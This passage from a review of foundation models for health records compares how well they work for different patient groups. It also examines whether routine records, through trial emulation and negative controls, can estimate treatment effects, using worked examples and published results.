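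For diagnosis, *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025) also favours comparing the share of cases found in each group. Its audit of a depression model found no statistically significant difference between white and non-white patients, but an audit of this size could easily miss a real gap. Only 872 patients had a confirmed depression status, about 235 of them non-white, and only those with depression count towards the share of cases found. Even with 100 cases in a group, a measured share of 60% has a 95% confidence interval from about 50% to 70%.

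Net benefit combines both kinds of error in one number, where *t* is the threshold:

net benefit = cases found − false alarms × t ÷ (1 − t)

With a threshold of 15%, the hospital is willing to follow up at most 20 people to find 3 cases, so 17 false alarms cancel out the benefit of finding 3 cases. Group A's net benefit is 140 − 360 × 3/17, or about 76 cases per 1,000 people, and group B's is about 59. *Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility* (Naderalvojoud, Curtin and colleagues, 2025) recommends comparing groups on a version of this measure at many thresholds, because a model can look fair at one threshold and unfair at another.

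### The same groups with and without pretraining

*A clinically meaningful foundation model evaluation for structured electronic health records* (Jeanselme, Jing and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the most useful tests of whether pretraining narrows gaps between patient groups. Its benchmark, FoMoH, compares six foundation models with conventional methods on the same patients. The team pretrained each model, with about 120 million parameters, from scratch on the records of about 6.7 million people at Columbia University's medical centre in New York, and separately on MIMIC-IV, from a Boston hospital. A simple regression, trained on up to 100,000 labelled examples, then turned the model's summary of a patient into a prediction. The conventional methods were regressions and decision trees trained for one task at a time, and the team reports whichever did best.

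The 14 tasks at Columbia were to predict death in hospital, a stay of more than a week, readmission within 30 days and 11 diagnoses, ranging from high blood pressure to pancreatic cancer. For the diagnoses, the researchers tested only people already at risk, because a clinic would have little reason to screen anyone else. They compared AUROCs by sex, race (Black and white patients) and how often people used care. For each, they took the largest difference between one group and everyone else. The Boston tests covered six tasks and did not compare groups by use of care.

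| Model | Average AUROC, Columbia | Average gap, Columbia | Average AUROC, MIMIC-IV | Average gap, MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best conventional method | 0.76 | 0.14 | 0.76 | 0.13 |
| MOTOR | 0.79 | 0.06 | 0.79 | 0.04 |
| CEHR-GPT | 0.76 | 0.07 | 0.78 | 0.05 |
| Llama | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.76 | 0.05 |
| Mamba | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.04 |
| CEHR-BERT | 0.73 | 0.09 | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| CORE-BEHRT | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.70 | 0.06 |

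All six pretrained models had smaller gaps than the conventional methods, though most were no more accurate on average. A smaller gap is not always an improvement. As a rough illustration, suppose two equal-sized groups score equally far above and below the Columbia average. The conventional method would score 0.83 for the better-off group and 0.69 for the worse-off group. MOTOR, which learns to predict the time until each of about 8,000 medical codes appears, would score 0.82 and 0.76, a large gain for the worse-off group. CORE-BEHRT would score 0.72 and 0.64, which narrows the gap but leaves both groups worse off.

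The averages also include rare diseases, for which a few cases can change the result. For coeliac disease, the gap by race was about 0.4 with both MOTOR and the best conventional method. The three hospital outcomes are more common, so their results are steadier. MOTOR had the smaller gap in all nine comparisons of these outcomes by sex, race and use of care. For death in hospital, the gap by use of care fell from 0.075 to 0.028, but for readmission, the gap between the sexes barely changed, from 0.075 to 0.070. Llama widened the gap between the sexes for long stays from 0.101 to 0.116.

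Jeanselme and colleagues urge caution, partly because race was missing for 61.7% of the Columbia patients. When labelled examples were scarce, the pretrained models at Columbia were also less well calibrated than the best conventional method, with an average calibration error of 0.07 to 0.08 compared with 0.04.

FoMoH tests pretraining more than it tests broad data, because its models were pretrained and tested in the same health system. A Mamba model pretrained at Stanford was less accurate at Columbia than both the local Mamba and the conventional methods. But its gaps by sex and race each averaged about 0.06 across the 14 tasks, similar to the local version's 0.05 and 0.07, so the small gaps did not depend on pretraining on Columbia's patients. The model's design may have contributed, as it seems to have for TRisk, whose scores varied less between groups than those of simpler models trained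 on the same people.

In *Are ECG Foundation Models Always Better?*, Patel, An and Chen (2026) used electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity, to predict heart failure in 187,694 patients with high blood pressure or a previous heart attack. To separate the effect of pretraining from that of network design, they tested the same network with and without pretraining on about 1.5 million recordings, along with a much smaller conventional network.

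| Model | Parameters | C-index | Largest gap between racial groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large network, pretrained | 90.9 million | 0.791 | 0.028 |
| Large network, not pretrained | 90.9 million | 0.789 | 0.055 |
| Small network, not pretrained | 2.5 million | 0.800 | 0.050 |

Pretraining halved the racial gap and hardly changed the average. But the small network was the most accurate for white, Black and Asian patients, so a hospital that chose the model with the smallest gap would get worse predictions for all three groups. The halving is also uncertain, because Patel and colleagues did not test whether the differences between gaps were statistically significant, and only 3% of the patients were Asian. They also kept the pretrained network frozen but trained the other two in full, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of pretraining.

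In *Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing* (2025), the model that did best for most groups in MIMIC-IV scored 50% for Asian patients, the same as guessing. A fine-tuned Llama language model had the highest minimum score across racial groups, but that was only 56.4%. A hospital could reasonably decline to use either model for the patients it served worst.

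### From newborns to people in their nineties

Ma and colleagues report that ReClaim's average AUROC peaks at 77.6% for people in their fifties, then falls to 72.7% for people in their eighties and 66.3% for those in their nineties. So this model, too, is less reliable for the 86-year-old whom trials exclude than for a 55-year-old. MarketScan has relatively little data on people her age, and most of them have several illnesses, which makes it harder to tell who will develop another. The difference between women (76.0%) and men (74.7%) is small.

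These figures cannot show whether pretraining narrowed the gap, because they cover only ReClaim, not LightGBM or Delphi. The breakdown also leaves out race, income and type of insurance plan.

Curiosity's developers tested it on children of different ages. The table gives AUROCs for Nagarathnam and colleagues' four tasks. They left out the disease tasks for children under two because too few of those children had the outcomes.

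| Age | Readmission within 30 days | New asthma | Asthma attack | Sickle cell crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 28 days | 0.718 | – | – | – |
| 28 days to 12 months | 0.788 | – | – | – |
| 13 to 23 months | 0.818 | – | – | – |
| 2 to 5 years | 0.854 | 0.785 | 0.848 | 0.847 |
| 6 to 11 years | 0.843 | 0.783 | 0.852 | 0.820 |
| 12 to 17 years | 0.841 | 0.742 | 0.829 | 0.829 |
| Adults | 0.799 | 0.769 | 0.834 | 0.915 |

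Asthma predictions were about as good for children as for adults, and readmission predictions were better from the age of two. Sickle cell crises (episodes of severe pain and other complications of an inherited blood disease) were harder to predict in children, by a margin too large to be chance. This is possibly because adults have had more time to build up a record of earlier crises, which would help the model identify who is likely to have another.

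Newborns had the lowest score, although the dataset includes 12.5 million of them, more than any other group of children. A newborn leaving hospital has only a few days of history, regardless of how many other newborns are in the dataset. Infants between 28 days and 12 months had the largest errors in predicted length of stay, averaging 3.8 days compared with 2.8 for adults.

The first version of Curiosity excluded children, so no earlier result shows how much adding them helped. Nagarathnam and colleagues counted the training patients by race, but they acknowledge that their averages may hide differences between clinically important groups, and they call for further tests.

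### Why well-represented groups can still do worse

Some gaps in AUROC between groups would remain even if a model predicted everyone's true risk exactly. For example, two groups could each have an average risk of 15%. In the first, half the people have a risk of 2% and half have a risk of 28%. In the second, half have a risk of 10% and half have a risk of 20%. The model would have an AUROC of 0.75 in the first group but only 0.60 in the second, because the risks in the second group are more alike. This gap is not a sign of unfair treatment, and collecting more records would not close it.

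A study of opioid use by Naderalvojoud and colleagues may show the same effect in real patients. Their model, a regression rather than a foundation model, predicts which patients will receive a new opioid prescription between 90 and 180 days after surgery. It had an AUROC of 0.74 at Stanford, where the team built it, and 0.70 among 397,150 American veterans. After retraining on 80% of the veterans, it scored 0.82 on the rest. Accuracy rose for most groups, but gaps remained between patients who had and had not taken opioids before surgery, and between patients with different numbers of other illnesses.

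Before retraining, the AUROC was 0.63 for veterans with earlier opioid prescriptions and 0.68 for those without, both lower than the 0.70 for all veterans. One would expect this if earlier use is a strong predictor, because it helps rank the whole population but cannot separate patients who all have it. But the model also underestimated the risk for many patients with earlier prescriptions.

Naderalvojoud and colleagues also found that the model was useful for previously exposed patients only at a threshold of about 50%, compared with 20% for patients in general. Part of this difference comes from how common the outcome is. If half of a group will have the outcome, following up everyone has a positive net benefit at any threshold below 50%, so a model has less benefit to add.

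Ordinary training can also lower the average error at the expense of accuracy for one group. Suppose training could produce either of two versions of a model. The specialised version has an error of 0.20 for group A and 0.40 for group B, and the balanced version has errors of 0.26 and 0.30. If A supplies 90% of the training data, the specialised version has the lower average error, 0.22 compared with 0.26, so training will favour it. If each group supplies half, the balanced version has the lower average error, 0.28 compared with 0.30.

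Equal numbers of patients may not produce that balance, because longer records contribute more data to pretraining. If group A's patients have nine times as many entries each, A still supplies 90% of the data. A group that sees doctors less often can therefore have little influence on the model even when all its members are included.

### What it costs to narrow a gap

Reweighting counts some patients more heavily in training. If group B makes up 10% of 1,000 patients, giving each of its members a weight of nine makes the two groups count equally, and training then favours the balanced version. However, error for group A rises from 0.20 to 0.26, and estimates become less stable. For calculating an average, the weighted sample carries only as much information as about 360 equally weighted patients, because the results depend heavily on the 100 people in group B.

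Developers can make a similar correction during pretraining without specifying patient groups. *Pretraining EHR Foundation Models with Patient-Aware Sampling* (Placidi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to control how much each patient contributes, so that people with long records no longer dominate by default. This raised the average AUROC on MIMIC-IV, which suggests that correcting the imbalance need not reduce overall accuracy. The next step is to check whether people with short records gained most.

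Setting a different threshold for each group changes who gets help without changing the model. In the invented hospital, lowering group B's threshold from 15% to 7.5% would find 60 more cases but would require following up 300 more people. Doubling B's predicted risks, which the model had understated by half, would have the same effect.

The two remedies differ when predictions are already correct. Suppose that among 1,000 younger people, 50 have a 20% risk and 950 have a 2% risk. An accurate model with a 15% threshold finds 10 of their 29 expected cases (34%), compared with 93% in group A. Recalibration can't help because the predictions are already right. To find the other 19 cases, the hospital would have to follow up all 950 people at 2% risk, giving them help it denies to people in group A with the same risk.

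Roy and colleagues compared two remedies on artificial data covering 16 diseases. Group-specific thresholds narrowed the gap in error rates in all 48 runs, by 0.285 on average, while recalibrating each group narrowed it in only 19. Either remedy would be harder to apply to real records, because staff need to know which group a patient belongs to, and race is often missing or wrong. If illness goes undetected more often in one group, thresholds that equalise error rates on recorded cases may also not close the true gap.

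Worst-group training minimises the largest group error instead of the average. In the earlier example, it would choose the balanced version even if B made up only 1% of the data, because that version's largest group error is 0.30 rather than 0.40. But chance errors in a very small group can distort the result. If one group's outcomes are simply hard to predict, as they may be for people in their nineties, training can also keep focusing on that group and miss improvements for everyone else.

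None of these methods adds information that a patient's record lacks. Zink and colleagues tried to add some by giving their diabetes model the illnesses that patients reported themselves. Among people who had trouble affording care, the share of new cases the model found rose from 58.2% to 69.4%, and the gap with people who had ordinary access largely disappeared. Adding only a marker for ordinary access made little difference. Most clinics do not routinely collect such reports, so they would have to ask their patients, including those who seldom come in.

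## Whether records can show what a treatment does

A model that predicts illness can use any pattern in the records, including doctors' tendency to give a drug to patients at high risk. To learn what the drug does, a researcher needs a treated group and an untreated group that would have fared about equally well without it. Broader data add more kinds of patients to both groups but don't change how doctors decided who got the drug.

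### Four parts of the error

Imai, King and Stuart (2008), in *Misunderstandings between experimentalists and observationalists about causal inference*, worked out where the error in such a comparison comes from. Let P be the average effect of a treatment in the whole population, S the average effect among the people studied, and D the difference in outcomes that the study finds between its treated and untreated groups. Then:

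P − D = (P − S) + (S − D)

The first bracket is sample selection error, which arises when the treatment works differently in the people studied than in everyone else. The second is treatment imbalance, which arises when the treated and untreated groups would have had different outcomes even without the treatment.

Suppose a drug lowers the yearly risk of death by 4 percentage points in people under 75 and by 2 points in older people, who make up half the population. Its true average effect is a 3-point reduction. A trial that enrols only people under 75 has a selection error of 1 point, and chance differences between its treatment groups might add another half a point. Records that cover both age groups in the right proportions have no selection error. But if the patients doctors chose to treat would have had a death rate 5 points higher than the others even without the drug, the drug will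 appear to raise the risk by 2 points in a simple comparison (−3 + 5).

Each bracket splits again into a part due to recorded characteristics and a part due to unrecorded ones, provided the two kinds don't interact. If diagnoses and test results account for 3 of the 5 points of imbalance, comparing patients with similar diagnoses and test results removes those 3 points. The records then show a fall of 1 point when the true fall is 3, which is still a larger error than the trial's.

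| Part of the error | Randomised trial | Large, representative record set, well matched |
|---|---|---|
| Selection, recorded characteristics | Remains, though weighting can correct it if the population's make-up is known | Near zero |
| Selection, unrecorded characteristics | Remains | Near zero |
| Imbalance, recorded characteristics | Zero on average; exactly zero if investigators balance the groups beforehand | Near zero |
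| Imbalance, unrecorded characteristics | Zero on average, and smaller in larger trials | Remains at any size |

As a record set grows, the unrecorded imbalance approaches a fixed value that is generally not zero and that we can't determine from the data. The right-hand column is also a best case, because insurance claims don't represent the uninsured and the formula leaves out measurement error and missing data, both common in routine records.

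Selection error can be small even in an unrepresentative sample. It equals the share of the population outside the study multiplied by the difference between the average effect outside and inside it. If a treatment works equally well in everybody, a trial of unusually healthy people still gives the right effect, although a model trained on those people might predict everyone else's risk badly. A broader sample therefore has less error to correct when estimating treatment effects than when predicting risk.

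Imai and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with two studies of breast cancer surgery. One was a trial at the US National Institutes of Health that randomly assigned 237 women to mastectomy or breast-conserving treatment. The women had agreed to random assignment and could travel for check-ups. The other study, by a government auditor, used registry data on about 5,000 patients from five states and four metropolitan areas, where the registry covered nearly every woman diagnosed. It found that the results of the trials held in the broader population. This agreement is more convincing than either study alone because the main risk in the trial was selection error, while the main risk in the registry study was imbalance between treatment groups.

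### Emulating a trial

Target trial emulation prevents some mistakes in the analysis of records because researchers have to fill in every part of a trial's protocol from the data. The table shows how Fan, Yang and colleagues did this for beta-blockers, which slow the heart, in *Evaluating bias in target trial emulation for heart failure* (2026). Their Oxford team included Shishir Rao and Kazem Rahimi, who also worked on TRisk.

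| Part of the protocol | What the researchers used |
|---|---|
| Who may enter | People aged 40 to 80 with heart failure and a weak pumping action, registered with a family practice for at least a year, with no beta-blocker in the past 12 months |
| Treatments | Starting a beta-blocker this month, or not starting one |
| Assignment | The doctor's actual decision, with statistical adjustment in place of chance |
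| Start of follow-up | The month of entry, for both groups |
| Outcome | Death from any cause within two years, from national records |
| Comparison | Everyone stays in their original group, whether or not they keep taking the drug |

They repeated this every month for five years, as if starting 60 small trials. A patient who didn't start the drug in March could enter again in April, so the totals they report, such as 417,330 for beta-blockers, can include the same person more than once.

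Counting deaths in both groups from the time when treatment is decided prevents a mistake called immortal time bias. Suppose 1,000 people are diagnosed with an illness, and 100 die within six months. Half of the 900 survivors then start a useless drug, and a tenth of each half die in the next six months. An analyst who counts from diagnosis finds 45 deaths among the 450 who took the drug (10%), and 145 among the 550 who didn't (26%). The drug appears to cut the risk of death by more than half, but only because people had to survive six months to take it. Counting from the six-month point gives 45 deaths out of 450 in each group.

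The mistake is common and can reverse a result. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, cite a review that found it in 57% of observational studies. They also describe a Swedish registry study in which the emulation agreed with an earlier trial on mortality, while conventional analyses with survivor biases found the opposite association.

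The hard part is making up for the lack of random assignment. Most researchers use a propensity score, the estimated probability that a patient with given characteristics would receive the treatment. They can match each treated patient to an untreated one with a similar score, or weight patients by the inverse of the probability of the treatment they got. If 100 patients have a score of 20%, about 20 will have taken the drug and 80 will not. With weighting, each of the 20 counts five times (1 ÷ 0.2) and each of the 80 counts 1.25 times (1 ÷ 0.8), so each group represents all 100 patients. This balances the characteristics included in the score, but balances others only to the extent that they are correlated with those.

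### Where the foundation model enters

Ma and colleagues, who built ReClaim, fed the model each patient's claims history up to the first prescription of a study drug and extracted the model's numerical summary of that history. They added this summary to the usual hand-picked list of age, sex, illnesses and medicines. They then calculated the score with a regression that discards unhelpful inputs, and matched patients one to one.

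The summary uses recorded information that the analyst's list had left out. It can therefore move characteristics such as frailty from the unrecorded row to the recorded row in the table of the four parts of the error.

A score that predicts prescriptions more accurately is not always better for matching patients. If a model predicted every prescription perfectly, all treated patients would score 100% and all untreated patients zero, so no treated patient could be matched with an untreated one. Some of what predicts a prescription, such as a clinic's preferred brand, may also have nothing to do with how patients fare. Adjusting for it removes no confounding and makes matches harder to find. The researchers therefore could not use accuracy in predicting prescriptions to check whether the summaries had reduced bias, and needed another test.

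### Outcomes that the drug cannot affect

ReClaim's test used negative control outcomes, which are events that the treatment should not cause or prevent. These included impacted earwax, ingrown toenails and sprained ankles. If people on one diabetes drug have 20% more earwax diagnoses than similar people on another, the drug is not the reason. They may see doctors more often, which would also lead to more diagnoses of depression.

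The expected absolute systematic error summarizes the results for many such outcomes in one number. For each outcome, the true ratio of event rates is 1, so its logarithm is 0. Suppose three of these outcomes, each measured in a huge sample, have estimated ratios of 1.25, 1.00 and 0.80. The logarithms are 0.22, 0 and −0.22, which average to zero, but their average distance from zero is 0.15. In real samples, chance accounts for some of that distance, so researchers fit a bell curve to the errors that chance doesn't explain and calculate the average distance from zero under the curve. An error of 0.15 means estimates are typically off by a factor of about 1.16.

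Ma and colleagues studied a million people whose claims were not used in training. Among them, they found 7,246 adults with type 2 diabetes who had newly started a GLP-1 agonist (such as semaglutide), an SGLT-2 inhibitor or a DPP-4 inhibitor. The main outcomes of interest were psychiatric, including depression and schizophrenia.

| Drugs compared | Error, usual list only | Error, with Delphi's summary | Error, with ReClaim's summary | Matched pairs, usual list | Matched pairs, with ReClaim |
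|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLP-1 and DPP-4 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 1,115 | 927 |
| GLP-1 and SGLT-2 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 2,052 | 1,839 |
| SGLT-2 and DPP-4 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 1,164 | 1,033 |

ReClaim's summaries cut the error by 50% to 90%, while Delphi's hardly helped and made one comparison worse. These results are the best evidence so far that a large model of routine records can help with estimating treatment effects as well as with prediction. They also suggest that medicines, procedures and costs, which Delphi leaves out, hold information about why doctors choose a drug.

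The paper gives no margin of error for these figures, so they are less certain than they look. The researchers dropped controls that affected fewer than 0.5% of people. In the first comparison, a control just above that limit would have about 11 cases in 2,230 people. Even with no bias, its ratio could easily fall anywhere between about 0.3 and 3.3. With that much noise, it takes many controls, most of them fairly common, to tell a systematic error of 0.04 from one of 0.16.

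A few of the controls may also be invalid, because GLP-1 drugs could affect them. "Difficulty sleeping" covers codes that include sleep apnoea, which the weight loss caused by these drugs can relieve. The list also includes nicotine dependence and opioid abuse, and researchers are studying whether GLP-1 drugs reduce addiction. If they do, the calculation counts a real benefit as bias.

The result for schizophrenia and other psychoses shows the kind of bias that negative controls can miss. With the usual list, 4 people on GLP-1 drugs had such a diagnosis, compared with 24 on DPP-4 inhibitors. With ReClaim's summary the numbers were 5 and 19, and after a final correction based on the negative controls the ratio was still 0.25 (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.67). A diabetes drug is very unlikely to prevent three-quarters of psychoses. More likely, people with psychosis seldom get the newer,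 more expensive injections, perhaps because of their insurance or because their doctors don't offer them. The listed exclusions don't mention earlier psychiatric illness, so some of the cases may be old ones. Differences in who gets each drug would have little effect on negative controls such as earwax or toenail problems, so the overall error could fall to 0.04 while the estimate for schizophrenia stayed badly wrong.

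ReClaim learned from 118 million people, but this comparison used its summaries for only 927 pairs. Those pairs are a selected group, because matching keeps only patients who resemble someone taking the other drug. Adding ReClaim's summary removed another 10% to 17% of pairs. Imai and colleagues point out that researchers who match usually have to change their question from the effect in the whole population to the effect in treated patients.

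### The Oxford heart failure study

Fan and colleagues set a harder test, because trials had already measured the effects they were trying to estimate. Beta-blockers reduce deaths in people with this type of heart failure, with a ratio of 0.69 compared with placebo. The drug digoxin had a ratio of 0.99 in its main trial, which is almost no difference. The researchers tried to recover both figures from British family practice records linked to hospital and death records.

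They adjusted for 39 characteristics in three ways: matching, weighting, and a method that models both treatment and death. The third method gives the right answer in large samples if either model is correct. For a fourth estimate, they used that method with a transformer, which took each patient's whole earlier record as input instead of the 39 characteristics.

| | Beta-blockers | Digoxin |
|---|---|---|
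| Trial result | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| Records, no adjustment | 1.13 | 2.05 |
| Matching | 1.03 | 1.29 |
| Weighting | 1.18 | 2.30 |
| Two-model method | 1.06 | 1.28 |
| Two-model method with transformer | 1.16 | 1.44 |

A ratio above 1 means more deaths among patients who started the drug. Every method made a life-saving drug look useless or harmful and a neutral drug look dangerous. The transformer did worse than simple matching for both drugs, but the methods shouldn't be ranked on this, because each estimates the effect in a slightly different group of patients. The two-model method's 95% confidence interval for digoxin ran from 1.25 to 1.30, a narrow range that the trial does not support. Newer evidence makes harm from digoxin even less believable. AlphaGalileo's *New positive data on old drugs* (2026) reports a pooled analysis of three trials, with more than 9,000 patients, that supports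 low doses of such drugs as an additional treatment.

The two groups were different. Of the patients who started digoxin, 87% had an irregular heartbeat called atrial fibrillation and 86% were taking diuretics, which relieve the fluid build-up of a failing heart. Among those who didn't start digoxin, the figures were 34% and 61%. The researchers could adjust for those differences, but not for the standard symptom grade or how well the heart pumps, which were missing for most patients, as in the TRisk study. Even heart rate, a main reason for prescribing either drug, was missing for more than half, so the researchers had to estimate it.

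An unrecorded difference between patients would have to be large to turn 0.69 into the transformer's 1.16. Suppose severe breathlessness triples the risk of death, and 68% of the people starting a beta-blocker have it, compared with 20% of the rest. The risk among starters would then be higher by a factor of (1 + 2 × 0.68) ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.20), or 1.69, and 0.69 × 1.69 is about 1.16. A gap this large is plausible, since doctors often add a heart drug because the patient has just got worse.

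Some other explanations fit less well. Patients who stopped taking their tablets would move a ratio towards 1 but not past it, and the typical patient had tablets for more than 80% of the follow-up. Digoxin's main trial enrolled patients with a regular heartbeat, unlike most of the people who started the drug in the records. But when the researchers analysed patients with and without atrial fibrillation separately, the apparent harm was greater in those without it, who were more like the trial's participants.

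The researchers also ran a simulation, and its results support the idea that missing information was the cause. They kept the real characteristics of the beta-blocker patients but simulated who got the drug and who died, making both depend on five recorded illnesses. The true ratio was 0.61, and the unadjusted estimate was 1.20. With all five illnesses included, the three standard methods gave estimates between 0.61 and 0.66. When the researchers left out two of the illnesses, weighting gave 0.78 and the two-model method gave 0.75. The transformer gave 0.64 in both cases, because the two illnesses were still in the records it used.

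The transformer made up for an analyst's poor choice of characteristics, which is a real advantage and the one Ma and colleagues hope for. But the simulation recorded everything that affected treatment. It shows that the methods work under that condition, and it cannot by itself prove that missing information about what affected treatment was the only problem with the real analysis. Doctors could also have relied on inaccurate records, which no simulation of this design would reveal.

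### Why both results can hold

The ReClaim and Oxford studies seem to contradict each other about whether a large model can remove confounding. Much of the difference comes from whom they compared. ReClaim compared people who had just started different diabetes drugs, so a doctor had recently decided that each of them needed more treatment. Epidemiologists call the alternative drug in such a comparison an active comparator. The Oxford study compared people who started beta-blockers, a type of heart drug, with people who didn't. Some of those who didn't were stable, and others may have been too frail for the drug. Doctors often avoid giving beta-blockers to people with asthma, which was more common in the group that didn't start them (34% compared with 24%).

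The confounding that ReClaim had to remove was therefore much smaller from the start. On the logarithmic scale of the negative controls, its comparisons began with errors of 0.10 to 0.16. The transformer's error in the Oxford study, measured against the trials, was 0.52 for beta-blockers and 0.37 for digoxin after adjustment. A summary that removes 0.1 from a small error might also remove about 0.1 from a large one, leaving most of it.

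The two studies also measured success differently. The Oxford study compared its results with a trial's, which exposes any bias that affects deaths. ReClaim was checked against unrelated diagnoses, a test that exposes only the biases those diagnoses share with the outcome of interest. If the Oxford researchers had used earwax as a control, people starting digoxin might have had no more of it than anyone else, and the analysis would have looked sound.

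Researchers would learn more by applying each study's test to the other than they did from either study alone. They could use ReClaim's summaries to emulate diabetes trials with known results, and use negative controls to check the Oxford data for bias. The Oxford team could also compare two heart drugs with each other, which they say might reduce the imbalance.

The drawback of an active comparator is that it changes the question. A patient deciding whether to take any drug at all wants to know what happens without one. Records contain nobody on placebo, so *Enhancing evidence-based care using trial emulation in electronic health records* (2026), which was modelled on a placebo-controlled trial of the SGLT-2 inhibitor empagliflozin, compared the drug with DPP-4 inhibitors instead. These can substitute for placebo if they have no effect on the outcome. Otherwise, the study measures only the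 difference between the two treatments.

### How often emulations agree with trials

Two case studies can't show how reliable the method is in general. *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (Wang and Schneeweiss, 2023) describes the largest planned test, RCT-DUPLICATE. The project emulated 32 drug trials in up to three American claims databases, including MarketScan, the source of ReClaim's training data. Wang and colleagues later collected 106 pairs of trials and emulations from 49 studies, including 29 pairs from RCT-DUPLICATE.

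| Pairs of trials and emulations | Number | Correlation between their results |
|---|---|---|
| RCT-DUPLICATE, all | 32 | 0.82 |
| RCT-DUPLICATE, close emulations | 16 | 0.93 |
| Meta-analysis, all | 106 | 0.58 |
| Meta-analysis, close emulations | 62 | 0.83 |

In a close emulation, the records captured the trial's comparison and outcome well, and the trial had no features that ordinary care lacks. The RCT-DUPLICATE team chose this definition after seeing the results, which probably inflates the figure of 0.93. The same definition also identified better emulations in the wider collection, which is somewhat reassuring.

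A high correlation doesn't mean that the estimates are right. If every emulation overstated the harm of a drug by the same factor, the correlation would still be perfect. Researchers therefore check each pair as well, using measures that *Cardiovascular outcomes of semaglutide and tirzepatide for patients with type 2 diabetes* (2025) sets out. One of them divides the difference between the two results, on the logarithmic scale, by their combined standard error:

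Z = (trial − emulation) ÷ √(trial's standard error² + emulation's standard error²)

A Z between −1.96 and 1.96 counts as agreement. For beta-blockers, the Oxford matching estimate of 1.03 and the trial result of 0.69 give a Z of about −3, so they disagree. But if the emulation had been smaller, with an interval from 0.6 to 1.8, Z would have been about −1.3 and the pair would have counted as agreeing, although one result shows a large benefit and the other none. A stricter measure requires both studies to agree on whether the drug has a statistically significant effect. In the meta-analysis, 79% of pairs agreed by Z and 50% by the stricter measure. By Fan and colleagues' count, 56% of RCT-DUPLICATE's emulations agreed with their trials.

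Many of the disagreements may come from emulations that answered a slightly different question, rather than from confounding. Heyard, Held and colleagues (2023), in *Design differences explain variation in results between randomized trials*, looked for features that distinguished the RCT-DUPLICATE pairs with conflicting results. Three features were enough to explain nearly all the variation beyond chance. In some trials, treatment began in hospital, where claims don't list individual drugs. Others made participants stop an existing medicine on entry, so part of the measured effect came from stopping it. And some drugs take a long time to work, while patients in ordinary care often stop taking them early. Heyard and colleagues call the analysis exploratory. It used only 29 pairs to choose among 1,024 combinations of features, so it could easily have found a good fit by luck.

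The RCT-DUPLICATE researchers were surprised that having a placebo group in the original trial made little difference to how well the trial and claims results agreed. This doesn't contradict the Oxford result, since RCT-DUPLICATE used another active drug in place of placebo rather than comparing treated people with untreated ones. The project also chose trials that looked feasible to emulate in claims data, so its results give a fair idea of what careful researchers can do with a well-chosen question but are a poor guide to studies of a drug and outcome picked at random.

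The overall average can also hide consistent errors in some emulations. Across all 106 pairs, emulations gave ratios 3% lower than trials on average, a difference that could be due to chance. Emulations based on claims alone gave ratios about 11% lower, which Wang and colleagues describe as underestimating treatment effects.

Emulations may also match trials more closely because researchers know the trial results in advance. Every emulation in the meta-analysis came after the trial it was meant to match, and only 17 of the 49 studies had a public protocol. A team has more reason to keep looking for mistakes when its first attempt disagrees with a famous trial than when it agrees. An earlier review by Hemkens and colleagues, which Wang and colleagues cite, included only studies of routine data that came out before the corresponding trials. Those studies markedly overstated the benefits of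 treatment. They weren't necessarily target trial emulations, so better design might have prevented some of the errors.

### Getting more out of the records

If the missing facts are in doctors' notes, a language model might recover them. *TRIALSCOPE* (Schneider, 2025) describes a system of the same name, built by Microsoft researchers and colleagues, that turns the free text of cancer patients' records into structured data. The system then fills in missing values with a statistical model, selects patients who fit a trial's rules, estimates the treatment's effect and runs a series of checks. The researchers simulated 11 published trials in advanced lung cancer. Nine had a hazard ratio to compare with, and all nine simulated results were statistically equivalent to the published ones. A simulation of a pancreatic cancer trial also matched.

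Nine out of nine is much better than the usual record in cancer. *Target trial emulation in oncology* (2026) reviewed 21 emulations and found that only 9 both produced an estimate within the trial's confidence interval and agreed with the trial on statistical significance. Those 9 had typically reproduced 80% of the trial's entry rules, compared with 52% for the rest. Entry rules for cancer trials often depend on details such as the spread of a tumour or a patient's fitness, which doctors write in notes but seldom code. TRIALSCOPE's use of free text could therefore explain its success. The same approach would be worth testing on heart failure, where a specialist's letter may well describe how breathless the patient is.

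In an editorial published with the study, Issa Dahabreh and colleagues argued that the checks didn't do enough to address unmeasured confounding, and that high-stakes decisions may still need direct evidence from trials. In a second editorial, David Ouyang and Jeffrey Drazen noted that cancer has clear diagnoses and outcomes, and that the system might not do as well with asthma or headache. The researchers also used the system to estimate the result of a lung cancer trial that had closed for lack of participants. The drug appeared to work and the estimate passed five checks, but no trial has confirmed it.

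Mayo Clinic's *‘Virtual clinical trials’ may predict success of heart failure drugs* describes a more modest goal. The researchers chose 17 drugs that were already in use for other conditions and had since been tested in large heart failure trials. Seven had helped and ten had not. The researchers emulated trials in the records of nearly 60,000 patients, measuring changes in blood markers of heart failure instead of deaths. They added a second model that predicts which proteins a drug will act on from its chemistry. The combination correctly predicted the direction of the trial results.

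Guessing that none of the drugs worked would have been right for ten of the 17, so the method adds information. It is hard to say how much of that information came from the records, because the chemical model doesn't depend on them. The chemical model also can't be confounded by doctors' choices, which may be partly why these emulations did well in the disease where Oxford's failed.

The lead researcher, Nansu Zong, acknowledges that the method doesn't yet predict the size of an effect. A company can still use it to decide which old drug to put into a trial next, but a doctor needs to know the size of the benefit to weigh it against the side effects.

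### Patients whom no trial enrolled

Wang and colleagues describe a way to study patients for whom there is no trial to check against. Researchers first emulate an existing trial among patients like its participants. If the results agree, they keep the same design and extend it to older people, pregnant women or people with several illnesses. The empagliflozin study went part of the way by relaxing the original trial's strict entry rules. (The alternative is to keep the trial's own effect and recalculate it for the new population.)

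Extending an emulation in this way assumes that confounding is no worse in the new patients than in the original ones. That is doubtful for the very old. Most 65-year-olds with a given condition get the standard treatment, so the choice depends little on the doctor's impression of them. For an 86-year-old, the doctor may decide mainly on how strong she looks, which claims and codes don't record. Suppose the fitter half of such patients get a drug that does nothing, and their yearly risk of death is 10%, compared with 30% for the others. The drug would appear to prevent two-thirds of deaths, and a perfect match with a trial in younger people would not reveal the error.

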